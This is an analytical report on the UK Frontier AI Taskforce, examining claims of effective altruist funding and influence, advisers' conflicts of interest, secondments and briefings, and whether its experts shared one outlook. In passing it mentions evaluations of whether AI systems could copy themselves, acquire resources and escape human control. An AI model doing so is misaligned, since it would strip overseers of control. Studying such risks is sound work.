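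Christiano had a more direct conflict of interest, which both articles mentioned only in passing. He sat on the taskforce's advisory board while an organisation he had co-founded was one of the taskforce's partners. If the board had any say in choosing partners or in how much to rely on them, Christiano would have needed to stand aside from those decisions. The taskforce's progress report disclosed that he had co-founded the organisation and announced the partnership about a page later, but did not explain how the taskforce would handle the conflict.

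Both articles called Christiano a supporter of effective altruism, and Byline Times called him an "EA evangelist". The Citizens cited his blogs and linked to a reading list of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum, but did not quote him describing himself.

The FTX connection was weaker. Ought, a research non-profit, received its $5 million in 2022. Byline Times quoted a columnist, Daniel Kuhn, who thought that everyone who had taken Bankman-Fried's money should return it, but the article did not report whether Ought had done so. It also wrongly attributed Kuhn's column to Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, instead of CoinDesk, the news site he wrote for.

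Bengio's profile was mostly about Google, which gave Mila $4.5 million over three years from 2016, $4 million over three years from 2020 and another $1.5 million in 2022. Corporate money on this scale could make an institute's director reluctant to criticise a company whose models the taskforce was going to test. The Citizens mentioned Open Philanthropy's $2.4 million for Mila only in Krueger's profile, because Krueger, who had studied under Bengio, helped to obtain it. Bengio's profile therefore didn't show that Mila had effective altruist money. Readers of the Byline Times article might also confuse this grant with Krueger's own $2.3 million, which appears two sentences later.

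The Citizens then tried to connect Bengio to British government contracts. Bengio co-founded Element AI, which ServiceNow bought in 2020, and he remained a research adviser to ServiceNow. ServiceNow had customers in Whitehall, and one of its partner firms had a £9 million contract with the Crown Prosecution Service. The Citizens asked whether these links had "any role to play" in Bengio's appointment. It offered no evidence that they did, and links this indirect count for little without evidence. Byline Times left the ServiceNow links out of its coverage.

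Clifford's case was stronger, and had nothing to do with effective altruism. Clifford was vice-chair of the advisory board and the Prime Minister's joint representative for the summit, on sabbatical from Entrepreneur First, an investment company that helps people start technology businesses. In 2022 the company raised £130 million from investors including Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, who had also invested in 2017. So a senior adviser on the government's dealings with AI companies had a business partly financed by the head of one of them. The Citizens did not report how much of the £130 million came from either man. It also discussed DeepMind's use of NHS patient data and Hassabis's attendance at a meeting of the government's Covid advisers, neither of which involved Clifford.

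The Citizens made one mistake that reversed the meaning of a government commitment. It wrote that the taskforce would work with OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, "who will get" early access to models for safety research. In fact, the companies had promised to give the taskforce access to their own models so that government researchers could test them. The mistake made an arrangement for outside scrutiny look like a favour to industry.

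The two pieces also make smaller errors in the same direction. The Citizens profiled Christiano, who was an adviser, and then called Krueger "the other expert researcher". The taskforce's other named researcher was its research director, Yarin Gal of Oxford, whom neither piece profiled. Byline Times wrote that effective altruism "centres on the idea of 'earning to give'", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. That was Bankman-Fried's plan, but it is one of several career strategies in the movement, and it doesn't fit Christiano and Krueger, who had gone into research.

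Before publication, Byline Times asked DSIT whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI and what the department's conflict-of-interest policy meant in practice. DSIT did not respond. The government had said that all taskforce appointments would comply with the department's normal policy, and on 18 October it had described how Hogarth's interests would be handled. Byline Times quoted the October statement as making Hogarth responsible and asked, "What about the rest of the group?" The Citizens' fuller quotation shows that the statement made Hogarth and DSIT jointly responsible. But it covered only the chair's interests, so the question about everyone else was a good one. DSIT could have answered it by publishing the advisers' interests and the steps it had taken. Its silence left outsiders unable to check whether Christiano held OpenAI shares or whether anyone had broken the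 rules, though it is not evidence of either.

### From funding to influence

The funders' own records list most of the grants that Clarke and The Citizens reported, as well as several that the two investigations missed. The records can only help with part of the question of whether this money affected British policy.

A grant is good evidence that a donor liked an organisation's work, but weaker evidence of what the organisation believes. Often those beliefs are already known. The Center for AI Safety, for example, had just organised a public statement about extinction. The Collective Intelligence Project's views were less obvious, but its grant is a poor guide to them because a single recommender's enthusiasm might explain it.

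A donor's power over an organisation depends on what share of its income the donor provides and whether the organisation could replace that money, so the size of a grant alone does not show it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the Center for AI Safety $22,000 in 2023, a trivial sum compared with Open Philanthropy's millions. Most of the partners' grants were for "general support", meaning that the recipient decided how to spend them. Such grants give a donor less control than a contract for specific work would, although an organisation hoping for another grant may not feel entirely free.

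The "three of the four partners" figure also needs to be compared with how common effective altruist funding was among the organisations the taskforce could have chosen. If, for example, only ten organisations could have tested advanced AI models for catastrophic risks in the summer of 2023, and eight of them had effective altruist donors, an official who picked four at random would get about three with such donors. If only two of the ten had such donors, three would be impossible, and even two would look suspicious. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones. But Open Philanthropy was by then such a large funder of AI safety research that it would be surprising if many specialist groups had received none of its money.

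The government had announced the summit and given the taskforce its focus on safety by 18 June, more than two months before the taskforce named its partners. The partnerships therefore cannot have caused the change of policy, although people at these organisations may have spoken to officials earlier in the year, which grant records would not show. The partners more plausibly affected what came next. ARC Evals specialised in testing whether an AI system could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and the taskforce planned to work closely with the team on risks "just beyond the frontier". This partnership would probably lead the government to spend more time on that danger.

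The money most plausibly influenced policy more slowly, in a way close to what Luke Kemp had described the year before as long-range regulatory capture. DSIT had almost no frontier AI expertise when Hogarth arrived, so it had to look outside. ARC Evals was one of the few groups that had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. Effective altruist donors had been funding its parent organisation, the Alignment Research Center, since at least March 2022, a year before ministers first announced the taskforce. On this account, officials went to the people who could do the work, most of whom had built their careers in a field that one group of donors had done a great deal to build. No donor had to lobby anyone, and officials need not have known where the money came from.

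This account fits the grants well, but so does a less worrying one, that the donors noticed a real problem early and the government was lucky somebody had prepared for it. The two accounts differ on whether qualified people with other views were available. Some clearly were, since Trail of Bits came from cybersecurity and the taskforce also recruited researchers from DeepMind and Microsoft, whose salaries had not depended on philanthropy. The Citizens asked why the government had not chosen "other researchers and experts with a different outlook", but it did not name anyone officials had considered and rejected.

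## How reporters traced advisers, secondments and briefings

Grant records cannot show who spoke to whom. In the same Politico Europe article, Laurie Clarke reported personal contacts between the government and people or groups with ties to effective altruism. They included a conference speech, a part-time placement in DSIT, a briefing to No 10, an adviser's job, a training course and a job advert. A placement in a ministry gives someone regular access to the officials who write policy, while a job advert gives access only to the person who gets the job.

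### Matt Clifford's conference appeal

In June 2023 Matt Clifford spoke at an effective altruism conference and urged attendees to join the government. He had a lot of influence over AI policy that summer. By his own account, he led the design of the taskforce and then the preparations and negotiations for the Bletchley summit. Attendees who wanted to work on AI risk were therefore hearing from someone close to the people hiring.

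The government told Politico that Clifford was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement". The wording is odd because the movement has no membership list to show who belongs to its core, and someone well outside that core could still share its views on AI. But there is little evidence of a closer tie. The Citizens looked for effective altruist money linked to the taskforce's advisers and listed none for Clifford, who describes his career as "at the intersection of AI, entrepreneurship, investing and public policy".

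The speech is better evidence of where Clifford looked for staff than of what he believed. DSIT then had almost nobody with frontier AI experience, and many effective altruists had spent years preparing for this kind of work. The appeal would be more worrying if he had made it only to them, because the applicants would then have leaned towards one view of the risks. Emran Mian, the DSIT director general responsible for digital technologies, said in November that the department had hired from universities and industry, but gave no further breakdown.

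Mian was speaking to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) inquiry. Clifford also gave evidence to the inquiry, two days before his summit job ended. He told MPs that he counted unacceptable bias in an AI system as a safety risk, and said, "I personally reject the long-term/short-term dichotomy". He also accepted that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk. The press had been criticising that choice for weeks by then, so his answers may reflect how he wanted to defend the summit more than how he had planned it.

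Clifford also had a route to Sunak outside the movement. According to an Observer profile carried by Magzter, he used his contacts at ARIA to arrange a meeting between Sunak, who was about to become Prime Minister, and Sam Altman, the co-founder of OpenAI. Sunak was impressed by Altman's early demonstration, but several sources told the newspaper that he did not grasp its implications, and the public reaction to ChatGPT later surprised him. If those sources are right, the meeting did little to change Sunak's priorities at first.

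### The forum notice and the training course

Clarke also pointed to an advert for taskforce jobs on the Effective Altruism Forum. A forum user, ojorgensen (2023), posted such a notice, titled *UK Foundation Model Task Force*, on 18 June 2023, the day the government announced Ian Hogarth's appointment. It consisted mostly of Hogarth's public appeal on Twitter to "people across the world" who were AI specialists or safety researchers, with a link to a form for expressions of interest. The user denied any affiliation with Hogarth or the taskforce and wrote that Hogarth "seems" to take existential risk seriously.

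The notice shows that effective altruists wanted these jobs, but not that the government advertised them on the forum. The post could still have affected the applicant pool much as a government advertisement would have, since a popular forum post attracts candidates whoever writes it, and this one received more than a hundred net votes.

The training course is the weakest of the links. Clarke reported that Chiara Gerosa was involved in a course run by BlueDot Impact, which teaches newcomers about AI safety and governance. A course can affect what people read and whom they meet, but people take and teach courses for many reasons. Showing that this one influenced a government decision would require evidence of what someone involved later advised and whether anyone acted on that advice.

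The Citizens found a firmer link of this kind for David Krueger, who had been a freelance career mentor for 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist institution, advising people interested in AI alignment. This suggests that Krueger approved of at least part of what the institution was doing.

### Nitarshan Rajkumar at DSIT

Nitarshan Rajkumar had considerable influence as senior policy adviser to the Technology Secretary. His Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative biography, *Nitarshan Rajkumar*, credits him with co-founding the institute and co-creating both the summit and the UK's supercomputing programme. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reports that when he left in August 2024, Clifford said few people deserved more credit for the government's progress in AI. Hogarth said he had done "an extraordinary amount" to make the institute happen. Tributes to departing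 colleagues tend to be generous, but both men knew his work.

His importance to the policy is therefore well established, but his connection with effective altruism is much less clear. Before joining the government he had been a software engineer at start-ups in San Francisco and an AI researcher at Mila, Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal. He was also a doctoral student at Cambridge. Krueger had studied at Mila and taught at Cambridge, so the two men moved in some of the same academic circles, but such overlap is common in a small field and is little evidence of either man's philosophy.

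The dates also make Rajkumar a weak example of one well-placed adviser changing the policy. By UKTN's account, he had spent two years advising DSIT and its predecessor, so he started around August 2022. He was already there when ministers published the white paper, which contained only four words on existential risk. Either he did not yet want a policy centred on frontier risk, or he wanted one and could not get it until something else changed.

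### Secondments from think tanks

Jess Whittlestone was head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank that Luke Kemp had described in 2022 as an example of effective altruist influence on government. In a briefing paper it produced with a security centre at the Alan Turing Institute (Janjeva and Mulani, 2023), CLTR describes itself, without mentioning effective altruism, as "an independent think tank" that works with governments to improve resilience to extreme risks.

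Nobody disputes that Whittlestone worked for DSIT. In a post about the summit, published on 14 November 2023, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wrote that she had taken on a secondment of one day a week to advise the department on "the government's ongoing approach to regulation". A secondment temporarily places an employee of one organisation in another. One day a week is not much, but regulation was the central issue in the argument. Somebody inside a department can also comment on early drafts of a proposal, while outside groups usually see it only after ministers have settled the main points.

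Kemp told Politico that he objected to placing think-tank staff in government. The objection follows from his earlier argument about long-range regulatory capture. On that view, a secondment is the last step because it puts an expert the donors favoured inside the ministry. If the think tank keeps paying the salary, its donors are in effect covering part of the cost of making public policy, and groups with less money cannot afford to lend staff. CLTR did not say who was paying for Whittlestone's day.

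Defenders of secondments usually argue that the civil service cannot train specialists fast enough. In this field, the most obvious alternative source of staff was the AI companies. Whittlestone made a point of not coming from them. In 2023 she told *TIME* that governments should not be "relying on pinky promises from companies", and she doubted the firms' claims that great benefits were imminent. *TIME* presented her as someone who took extreme risks seriously without the conflicts of interest of working in industry, though she had worked on safety policy with prominent AI companies. CLTR had effective altruist donors, however, so she was not free of every conflict.

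Whittlestone's public statements also fit badly with the idea that she was there to push extinction up the agenda. She told Politico that the government needed more independent experts. She had encouraged officials to involve AI ethics researchers in the summit, and had co-written a paper arguing that the distinction between near-term and long-term risks was unhelpful. She told *TIME* that, as someone who had mostly worked on extreme risks, she was "almost worrying that that's gone too far", and she named inequality, disinformation and the concentration of power as subjects that British policy was neglecting. After the summit, CLTR asked the government to draw on a wider range of civil-society groups. Nobody outside DSIT knows whether her private advice was the same, but someone who wanted ministers to think only about extinction would have had little reason to say these things publicly.

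When the UK government (2024) defended its approach to regulation in February 2024, it listed "leading voices in civil society and academia" who had endorsed it, and quoted Whittlestone's praise for "balancing innovation and risk mitigation". It did not mention that she had been advising DSIT on that approach three months earlier, and critics seem to have missed this. Her praise may well have been sincere, and the secondment may have been over by then, but the government should still have told readers about it, because they would naturally have taken her for an outsider.

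The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that began at Oxford, stated in its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* that it had given British policymakers "extensive advice", written them several memos and supported DSIT "through secondments". GovAI did not name the secondees or say how long they stayed. Annual reports are partly for donors, so organisations have some reason to exaggerate their influence in them. But GovAI could hardly have invented the secondments, and they suggest that the practice extended beyond Whittlestone.

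Such secondments have continued. *Bill Anderson-Samways*, a page published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, describes a senior researcher who also works under contract for RAND and part-time on secondment in the Cabinet Office. An official with three employers may be very well informed, but outsiders will struggle to tell whose priorities he is serving at any given time.

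### The briefing to No 10

Clarke reported that CLTR had presented a paper on frontier regulation to No 10. On the face of it, this is the article's best example of influence, since policy then moved in the direction the paper recommended.

*Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety*, published in July 2023, gave three reasons why the most capable models are hard to regulate. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, so a regulator that waits for proof of harm may act too late. Developers cannot reliably stop people misusing a model once it is available, and it is difficult to keep a model's abilities from spreading to others. The paper called industry self-regulation an important first step, but said governments would have to set standards and make companies comply.

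The paper had 24 authors, including Markus Anderljung of GovAI, who was listed first, and Whittlestone. Jade Leung, then OpenAI's governance lead, was also an author, as were her colleagues Miles Brundage and Cullen O'Keefe. Other authors included Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Divya Siddarth, co-founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, which soon became one of the taskforce's partners. A think tank with effective altruist donors was therefore presenting No 10 with a paper written partly by employees of companies that would be regulated under its proposals. Microsoft's name might have persuaded an official, or the argument itself might have. Ministers openly worked closely with companies. In a statement of 19 September, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), they called industry collaboration "the backbone" of the British approach to AI safety.

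The significance of a presentation also depends on who attended. A presentation "to No 10" might mean an hour with the Prime Minister's closest advisers, who could act on it the same week, or a meeting with a junior official who wrote a note that nobody read.

By the end of 2023 the government had adopted some of what the authors wanted:

| What the paper proposed or considered | British policy by the end of 2023 |
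|---|---|
| Risk assessments before a model's release | Nine companies agreed to government testing before release, without any legal obligation |
| Outside scrutiny of models | A public institute to test them |
| Enforcement powers for a supervisory authority | None specific to frontier AI |
| Licences for frontier developers | None |

The government took up the voluntary and scientific parts of the briefing's case and left out the parts that would have bound companies, so the briefing persuaded No 10 only in part, if at all. Clifford told the MPs that the companies could "in theory" walk away from the testing agreement the next day. Mian told them that DSIT saw no need for an AI bill, because regulators had not shown that they lacked powers.

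The paper also came out after Sunak had announced the summit and appointed Hogarth, so the published version cannot have caused either decision, though officials could have seen a draft or heard the argument from one of its authors in the spring. The word "frontier", which Hogarth put in the taskforce's name that September, is a more promising clue to the paper's influence. But OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic had launched the Frontier Model Forum in July, so he could have picked up the word from almost anyone he was dealing with.

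To show that the briefing changed policy, a reporter would first need its date and the names of the officials who attended. The reporter would also need to learn from earlier drafts or emails what those officials were already planning, since people often sit through a presentation of something they have already decided to do. Policy would then have to change in a way that specifically matched the paper, and preferably in a way that no company or other adviser was also suggesting. An official's note saying "we should adopt the threshold in section four" would be enough, but testing models before release would not, because the companies were already doing some of it. Freedom of information requests can sometimes produce such notes, although departments may withhold material about how they formed a policy.

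A less dramatic case comes closer to meeting this standard than the presentation to No 10 does. Nikhil Mulani and Whittlestone wrote a GovAI blog post proposing that developers of foundation models in the UK share information about them with the government. Before the summit, officials published a 50-page document, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, on practices that companies might adopt. CLTR said on its website that it "contributed to and reviewed some parts", especially those on model reporting and information sharing. This still falls short of proof, because only a comparison of the drafts would show which sentences CLTR changed, and the document did not bind companies.

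### Lobbying or events

The government told Politico that effective altruism had not shaped its policy. This denial is too broad to check. Officials probably believed it, but they could have believed it even if Kemp were right.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where Kemp also worked, told Politico that events had changed but the lobbying had not. Belfield was not a neutral observer, having written with GovAI researchers in favour of regulating the computing hardware behind AI, and people who work on a cause often prefer to credit the facts for its success. Still, the record of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) supports the claim. According to its *Our Work* page, the think tank published *Future Proof*, a report on extreme risks, in June 2021. In 2022 it submitted evidence to a government review of computing power in August, published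 AI policy proposals in September, and gave evidence to a parliamentary inquiry on AI in November. The white paper appeared four months later and hardly mentioned the risks CLTR cared about most, yet within another three months the Prime Minister was planning a summit on them.

If nearly two years of lobbying had so little visible effect, it is hard to see how a little more in the spring of 2023 could have changed the government's position. Politicians would have noticed other developments without a think tank's help. ChatGPT had by then reached a huge public, OpenAI had released a much stronger model in March, and the heads of the leading companies were telling ministers in person that their products might become dangerous.

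Belfield's distinction between events and lobbying is somewhat blurred, because some of the events were also lobbying. The one-sentence statement on extinction made headlines around the world in May, and the Center for AI Safety, which organised it, had effective altruist donors. Earlier work can also matter, because a minister who suddenly wants a policy on advanced AI has a few weeks to find one and tends to choose from existing proposals. CLTR and GovAI had theirs ready. In its annual report, GovAI called 2023 "the moment we had spent years preparing for", a favourable description of roughly what Kemp was complaining about.

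Most plausibly, events made Sunak want to act, and the people with prepared proposals then had considerable influence over what he did. That would explain why Rajkumar and CLTR got so little into the white paper and so much into the summit. If so, access in the summer and autumn mattered more than access in the spring, and Whittlestone's secondment and the known contributions to summit documents fall mostly in that later period. After the summit, between March and May 2024, CLTR was still advising DSIT teams on frontier regulation and was also briefing Labour, which won the election that July.

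### Jade Leung

Jade Leung rose higher in government than anyone else who had worked on the frontier-regulation paper. She joined the institute as chief technology officer in October 2023, according to BusinessCloud. On 15 August 2025 Keir Starmer appointed her to succeed Clifford as his AI adviser. According to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), she would report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary and keep her job at the institute.

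Jade Leung's career gave reporters plenty to write about by the standards of the 2023 investigations. GovAI's *Jade Leung* page describes her as a co-founder of the organisation and its former head of research and partnerships, based at the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research centre in Oxford. The page also lists the AI chapter of *Future Proof*, CLTR's 2021 report, among her publications. Open Philanthropy was GovAI's largest funder, and in early 2024 GovAI was still legally housed within Effective Ventures, the charity that had also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. These ties are closer than any the critics had identified for Clifford, but they don't establish that Leung is an effective altruist, and GovAI's biography does not call her one.

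Press coverage of the prime minister's new AI adviser focused on her past work at OpenAI, as in Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) and UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to the prime minister* (2025). Tech.eu mentioned GovAI in passing. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025), in Civil Service World, mentioned neither GovAI nor effective altruism. Clifford called her "a major upgrade on the last AI adviser".

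Reporters probably focused on OpenAI rather than GovAI mostly because OpenAI is much better known. It was also the more pressing issue. Leung had gone straight from a senior job at OpenAI to a senior job at the body that tests OpenAI's models, and a former employee may keep shares in the company, friends there and a particular view of it. Byline Times had asked in 2023 whether Paul Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. Neither the government's announcement nor Markson's article addressed the same question about Leung.

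Her public remarks have been fairly mild. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), she said she was kept up at night by "the relative speed of the technology" compared with governments and other institutions that have to respond to it. People on either side of the argument about extinction could share that worry.

In September 2026 Leung gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the new AI Taskforce, and would take a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. It mentioned neither OpenAI nor GovAI. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, thanked her for building up the institute, for an AI deal with Ukraine and for the AI Growth Zones, where the government wants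 companies to build data centres.

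## The charge that the taskforce drew on one school of thought

The money and meetings that reporters traced don't show whether the people around the taskforce thought alike, because a researcher can take an effective altruist's grant and still disagree with effective altruists about AI. Critics who believed these people thought alike were describing a three-step process. A government body chooses experts who share certain assumptions. Those assumptions determine which risks the body studies. The body then publishes findings about those risks, and ministers take the findings as proof that they picked the right experts.

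A body whose staff all worry about biological weapons might test whether a chatbot can help someone grow a pathogen, find that it helps a little, and win a bigger budget to find out more. If none of the staff checked whether a benefits office was using the same chatbot to turn down claims, the body would have nothing to report about benefits and no reason to hire anyone who understands them. The process is not entirely circular, because the tests could show that the chatbot doesn't help anyone grow a pathogen, but they could not show that the staff should have been looking at benefits instead.

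AlgorithmWatch argues that longtermist calculations influence the choice of risks in this way, because imagined catastrophes come with "large hypothetical numbers" while everyday harms are harder to quantify. There is good evidence that British officials were using a narrow definition of safety by September 2023. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) was a government unit that worked on the responsible use of data and algorithms. On 5 September its staff told their advisory board that, for the taskforce and the summit, "safety" meant "long-term frontier risks concerning AI", according to CDEI's *Minutes* (2023). Matt Clifford told MPs after the summit that he counted bias as a safety risk, but officials had not been using the word that way while planning the summit.

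Critics meant different things by "one school of thought". The Citizens meant effective altruism. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, worried about a "narrow range of interests", which could equally mean commercial interests. *Nature* complained about "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" in a 2023 editorial, which the AI Now Institute excerpts in *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Others objected that nearly everyone involved was a technical specialist. Each complaint could be right while the others were wrong, since a group of computer scientists, for example, may hold many different philosophies.

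Some academic work supports the idea that AI safety researchers form a close community. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the field's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They described close networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, all of which could lead members to think alike. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats safety and ethics as separate fields that often share terms but have different aims, and says effective altruism has heavily influenced the safety side. An official who recruited only from AI safety would probably get less variety of opinion than they would expect from the number of candidates.

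*Whose Safety?*, a November 2026 paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, still called the community "dynamic, yet insular". It also followed Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in tracing the field's intellectual roots to eugenics. This claim about the history of ideas is little evidence of what any particular member of the taskforce believed.

### What technical experts can settle

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, objected before the taskforce had named its advisers. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), an article in *Science*, they called the prevailing technical agenda "inadequate to address critical questions". They wrote that AI companies were putting money into safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products, and cited the taskforce's £100 million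 as an example of governments becoming interested too.

Lazar and Nelson wanted governments to take a "sociotechnical" approach to advanced AI, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. A laboratory test can show, for example, how often a model gives wrong answers about tenancy law, but not whether a council's overworked staff will check an answer before they evict someone, or how many such mistakes the town should tolerate. Two weeks after the summit, according to Stanford HAI (2024), Lazar helped run a workshop that brought together safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability, so he evidently thought the two groups could work together.

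Mhairi Aitken, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, called on policymakers to centre the communities that AI affects. Adding professors from other departments would not meet this demand. A claimant wrongly flagged for fraud by an algorithm may know things about the system that programmers and philosophers don't. Such people could help decide which risks to prioritise, though they could not tell the taskforce much about unreleased models.

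Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, two Edinburgh professors, responded directly to the Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023) in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*. They accepted that the government needed extensive technical expertise, but doubted that it could make AI safe with that alone. They pointed out that car engineers had used crash-test dummies modelled on the average man and built cars that killed women at higher rates. The makers of pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen, had not ensured that the devices worked on darker skin, and during the pandemic the devices failed to detect dangerously low levels. Vallor and Luger also argued that the best existing tools for AI safety, such as algorithmic auditing, came from teams that included social scientists and philosophers. They added that if ministers wanted advanced AI to follow "our values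 and intentions", someone had to decide whose values and intentions those were.

The cars and oximeters are good examples of what specialists can miss, but they are weaker evidence about who should do the testing, because engineers can build a better crash-test dummy once somebody has noticed the problem. Vallor and Luger had a professional interest, since they ran BRAID, a publicly funded programme that does the kind of interdisciplinary work they recommended. They also overlooked the taskforce's partnership with the Collective Intelligence Project on "social evaluations".

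David Krueger, one of the taskforce's researchers, agreed with part of the critics' argument. In a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety*, he said that AI safety was "not purely a technical problem", because safety is expensive and companies have too little incentive to pay for something that benefits everyone. But he was talking about the safety of the human species, and someone can reject a purely technical approach while still putting extinction first.

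### Counting the people and partners

Hogarth's September report named seven members of the advisory board, three researchers and six outside organisations. The table gives the field of each and any link to effective altruism found in journalists' reports or funders' records. "None reported" is weak evidence that no link exists, because The Citizens profiled only four of these people.

| Role | Name | Field | Link to effective altruism |
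|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Yoshua Bengio | Machine learning | Grant to the institute he directs |
| Board | Paul Christiano | AI alignment | Grants to the organisation he co-founded; former adviser to Open Philanthropy |
| Board | Matt Clifford | Technology investment | Speech at a conference |
| Board | Matt Collins | National security | None reported |
| Board | Anne Keast-Butler | Intelligence; director of GCHQ | None reported |
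| Board | Alex van Someren | Science for national security; formerly venture capital | None reported |
| Board | Helen Stokes-Lampard | General practice | None reported |
| Researcher | Yarin Gal | Machine learning | None reported |
| Researcher | David Krueger | Deep learning and alignment | Research grants; mentoring for 80,000 Hours |
| Researcher | Nitarshan Rajkumar | Machine learning | None established |
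| Partner | ARC Evals | Testing models for dangerous abilities | Grants; part of the organisation Christiano co-founded |
| Partner | Center for AI Safety | AI safety research | Grants |
| Partner | Collective Intelligence Project | Public participation in technology | One small grant |
| Partner | Trail of Bits | Cybersecurity | None reported |
| Other group | Redwood Research | AI safety research | Grants |
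| Other group | RAND | Policy research | Grants |

Only one of the seven board members, Christiano, had a close personal link to the movement. A grant to Bengio's institute and a speech by Clifford are weak evidence of either man's philosophy. The other four were three national-security officials and a GP. The Citizens wrote that the taskforce included "several adherents" of effective altruism, but could point to only two of the ten people in the table, Christiano and Krueger.

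The board was much less varied in other ways. It had no ethicist, lawyer or social scientist, and nobody from a trade union or campaign group. Hogarth praised its "diverse expertise in AI research and national security", as Computer Weekly reported, but those are only two fields, and people in both can prioritise the same risks for different reasons. The director of GCHQ, for example, could worry that criminals will use AI to write malware without being a longtermist.

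Baroness Harding told Hogarth that the taskforce sounded like "a single-discipline task force rather than a multidiscipline one" on 12 September 2023, at the first hearing of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* inquiry. Hogarth had just cited the Warnock report, which preceded Britain's law on embryo research, to show what a state with enough expertise could do. Harding pointed out that Mary Warnock was a philosopher, and that the taskforce's board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society.

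Hogarth asked for patience, since he had been in the job for 11 weeks and would announce more members. He cited Stokes-Lampard as someone with a different point of view, because she would meet patients who had diagnosed themselves with ChatGPT. He called the focus on national security a "sequencing challenge", and said he had learned from start-ups that people who try to do everything at once tend to do nothing. He also cited WannaCry, the 2017 cyberattack that disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts and, by his figure, cost £90 million. That harm had already happened and the argument did not depend on longtermism, but it gave no reason why an ethicist would have slowed him down.

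The researchers are harder to judge because Hogarth named only three. All three worked in machine learning, and only Krueger had a clear link to effective altruism. Hogarth's unnamed recruits had experience at two technology companies, Microsoft and DeepMind, and at three AI safety groups: the Center for Human Compatible AI, the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research. At least two of these five organisations had effective altruist donors. Hogarth's report also dates Rajkumar's arrival at DSIT to April 2023, later than UKTN's account of his two years there implies. If Hogarth was right, Rajkumar arrived after the white paper was published, so its scant mention of existential risk is not evidence of his views or influence.

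The charge fits the partners best. Five of the six organisations had money from funders with ties to effective altruism, if RAND counts. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* reported that RAND had taken Open Philanthropy money, but RAND is a large think tank that works on many other subjects, whereas ARC Evals, the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research were specialist AI safety groups. The Collective Intelligence Project had money from Jaan Tallinn's fund, but it was doing what the critics wanted. It worked on Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public help to write the rules that a model follows, and AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* recommended this idea to the new safety institutes as a way to bring in citizens' voices.

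Trail of Bits was the exception on funding, and Heidy Khlaaf, who led its work for the taskforce, held a dissenting view. Khlaaf, an expert in safety-critical software, had criticised people who treat alignment and safety as the same thing. Casper cites her in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* when he calls this "a pervasive mistake".

The taskforce came closest to drawing on a single school of thought in its work on loss of control. People in the security services also worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, for their own reasons. The fear that an AI system might copy itself and escape human control came mainly from AI safety researchers, and the taskforce worked on it with ARC Evals, one of the groups closest to effective altruism.

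Hogarth widened the group over the next few months. The Frontier AI Taskforce's *Second progress report* (30 October 2023) listed 11 partners, including a biosecurity company and commercial AI firms. "Societal harm" was one of four subjects for the taskforce's demonstrations at the summit. Hogarth had also recruited Rumman Chowdhury, who once led Twitter's work on machine-learning ethics, to help study AI's effects on society.

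Chowdhury did not stay long. In February, Hogarth (2024) announced in *Third progress report* that she and the institute would "find other ways of collaborating", partly so that she could concentrate on other projects. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who had worked with DeepMind in its early days, took charge of research on societal impacts. The institute therefore continued this work without its best-known specialist in present harms. Krueger, the researcher with the clearest ties to effective altruism, left at the same time as Chowdhury.

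### Dissent among existential-risk researchers

Counting organisations may overstate the variety of their views if people in the field are afraid to disagree. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp complained of this fear when they published "Democratising Risk" in 2021. The paper criticised the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk, which they thought tied the study of extinction to a moral outlook that few people share. They wanted sounder methods, a wider range of researchers and democratic control over the field's recommendations.

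Cremer then described how colleagues had treated the paper. She and Kemp had written 28 versions and sent it to more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they chose because they expected scepticism. Many effective altruists judged the paper on its arguments and improved it. Others accused the two of bad intentions or tried to prevent publication, largely, Cremer said, for fear of offending funders. Senior scholars told them privately that people who criticised the movement's central figures could lose grants from bodies such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp lost sleep, friends and collaborators over the paper.

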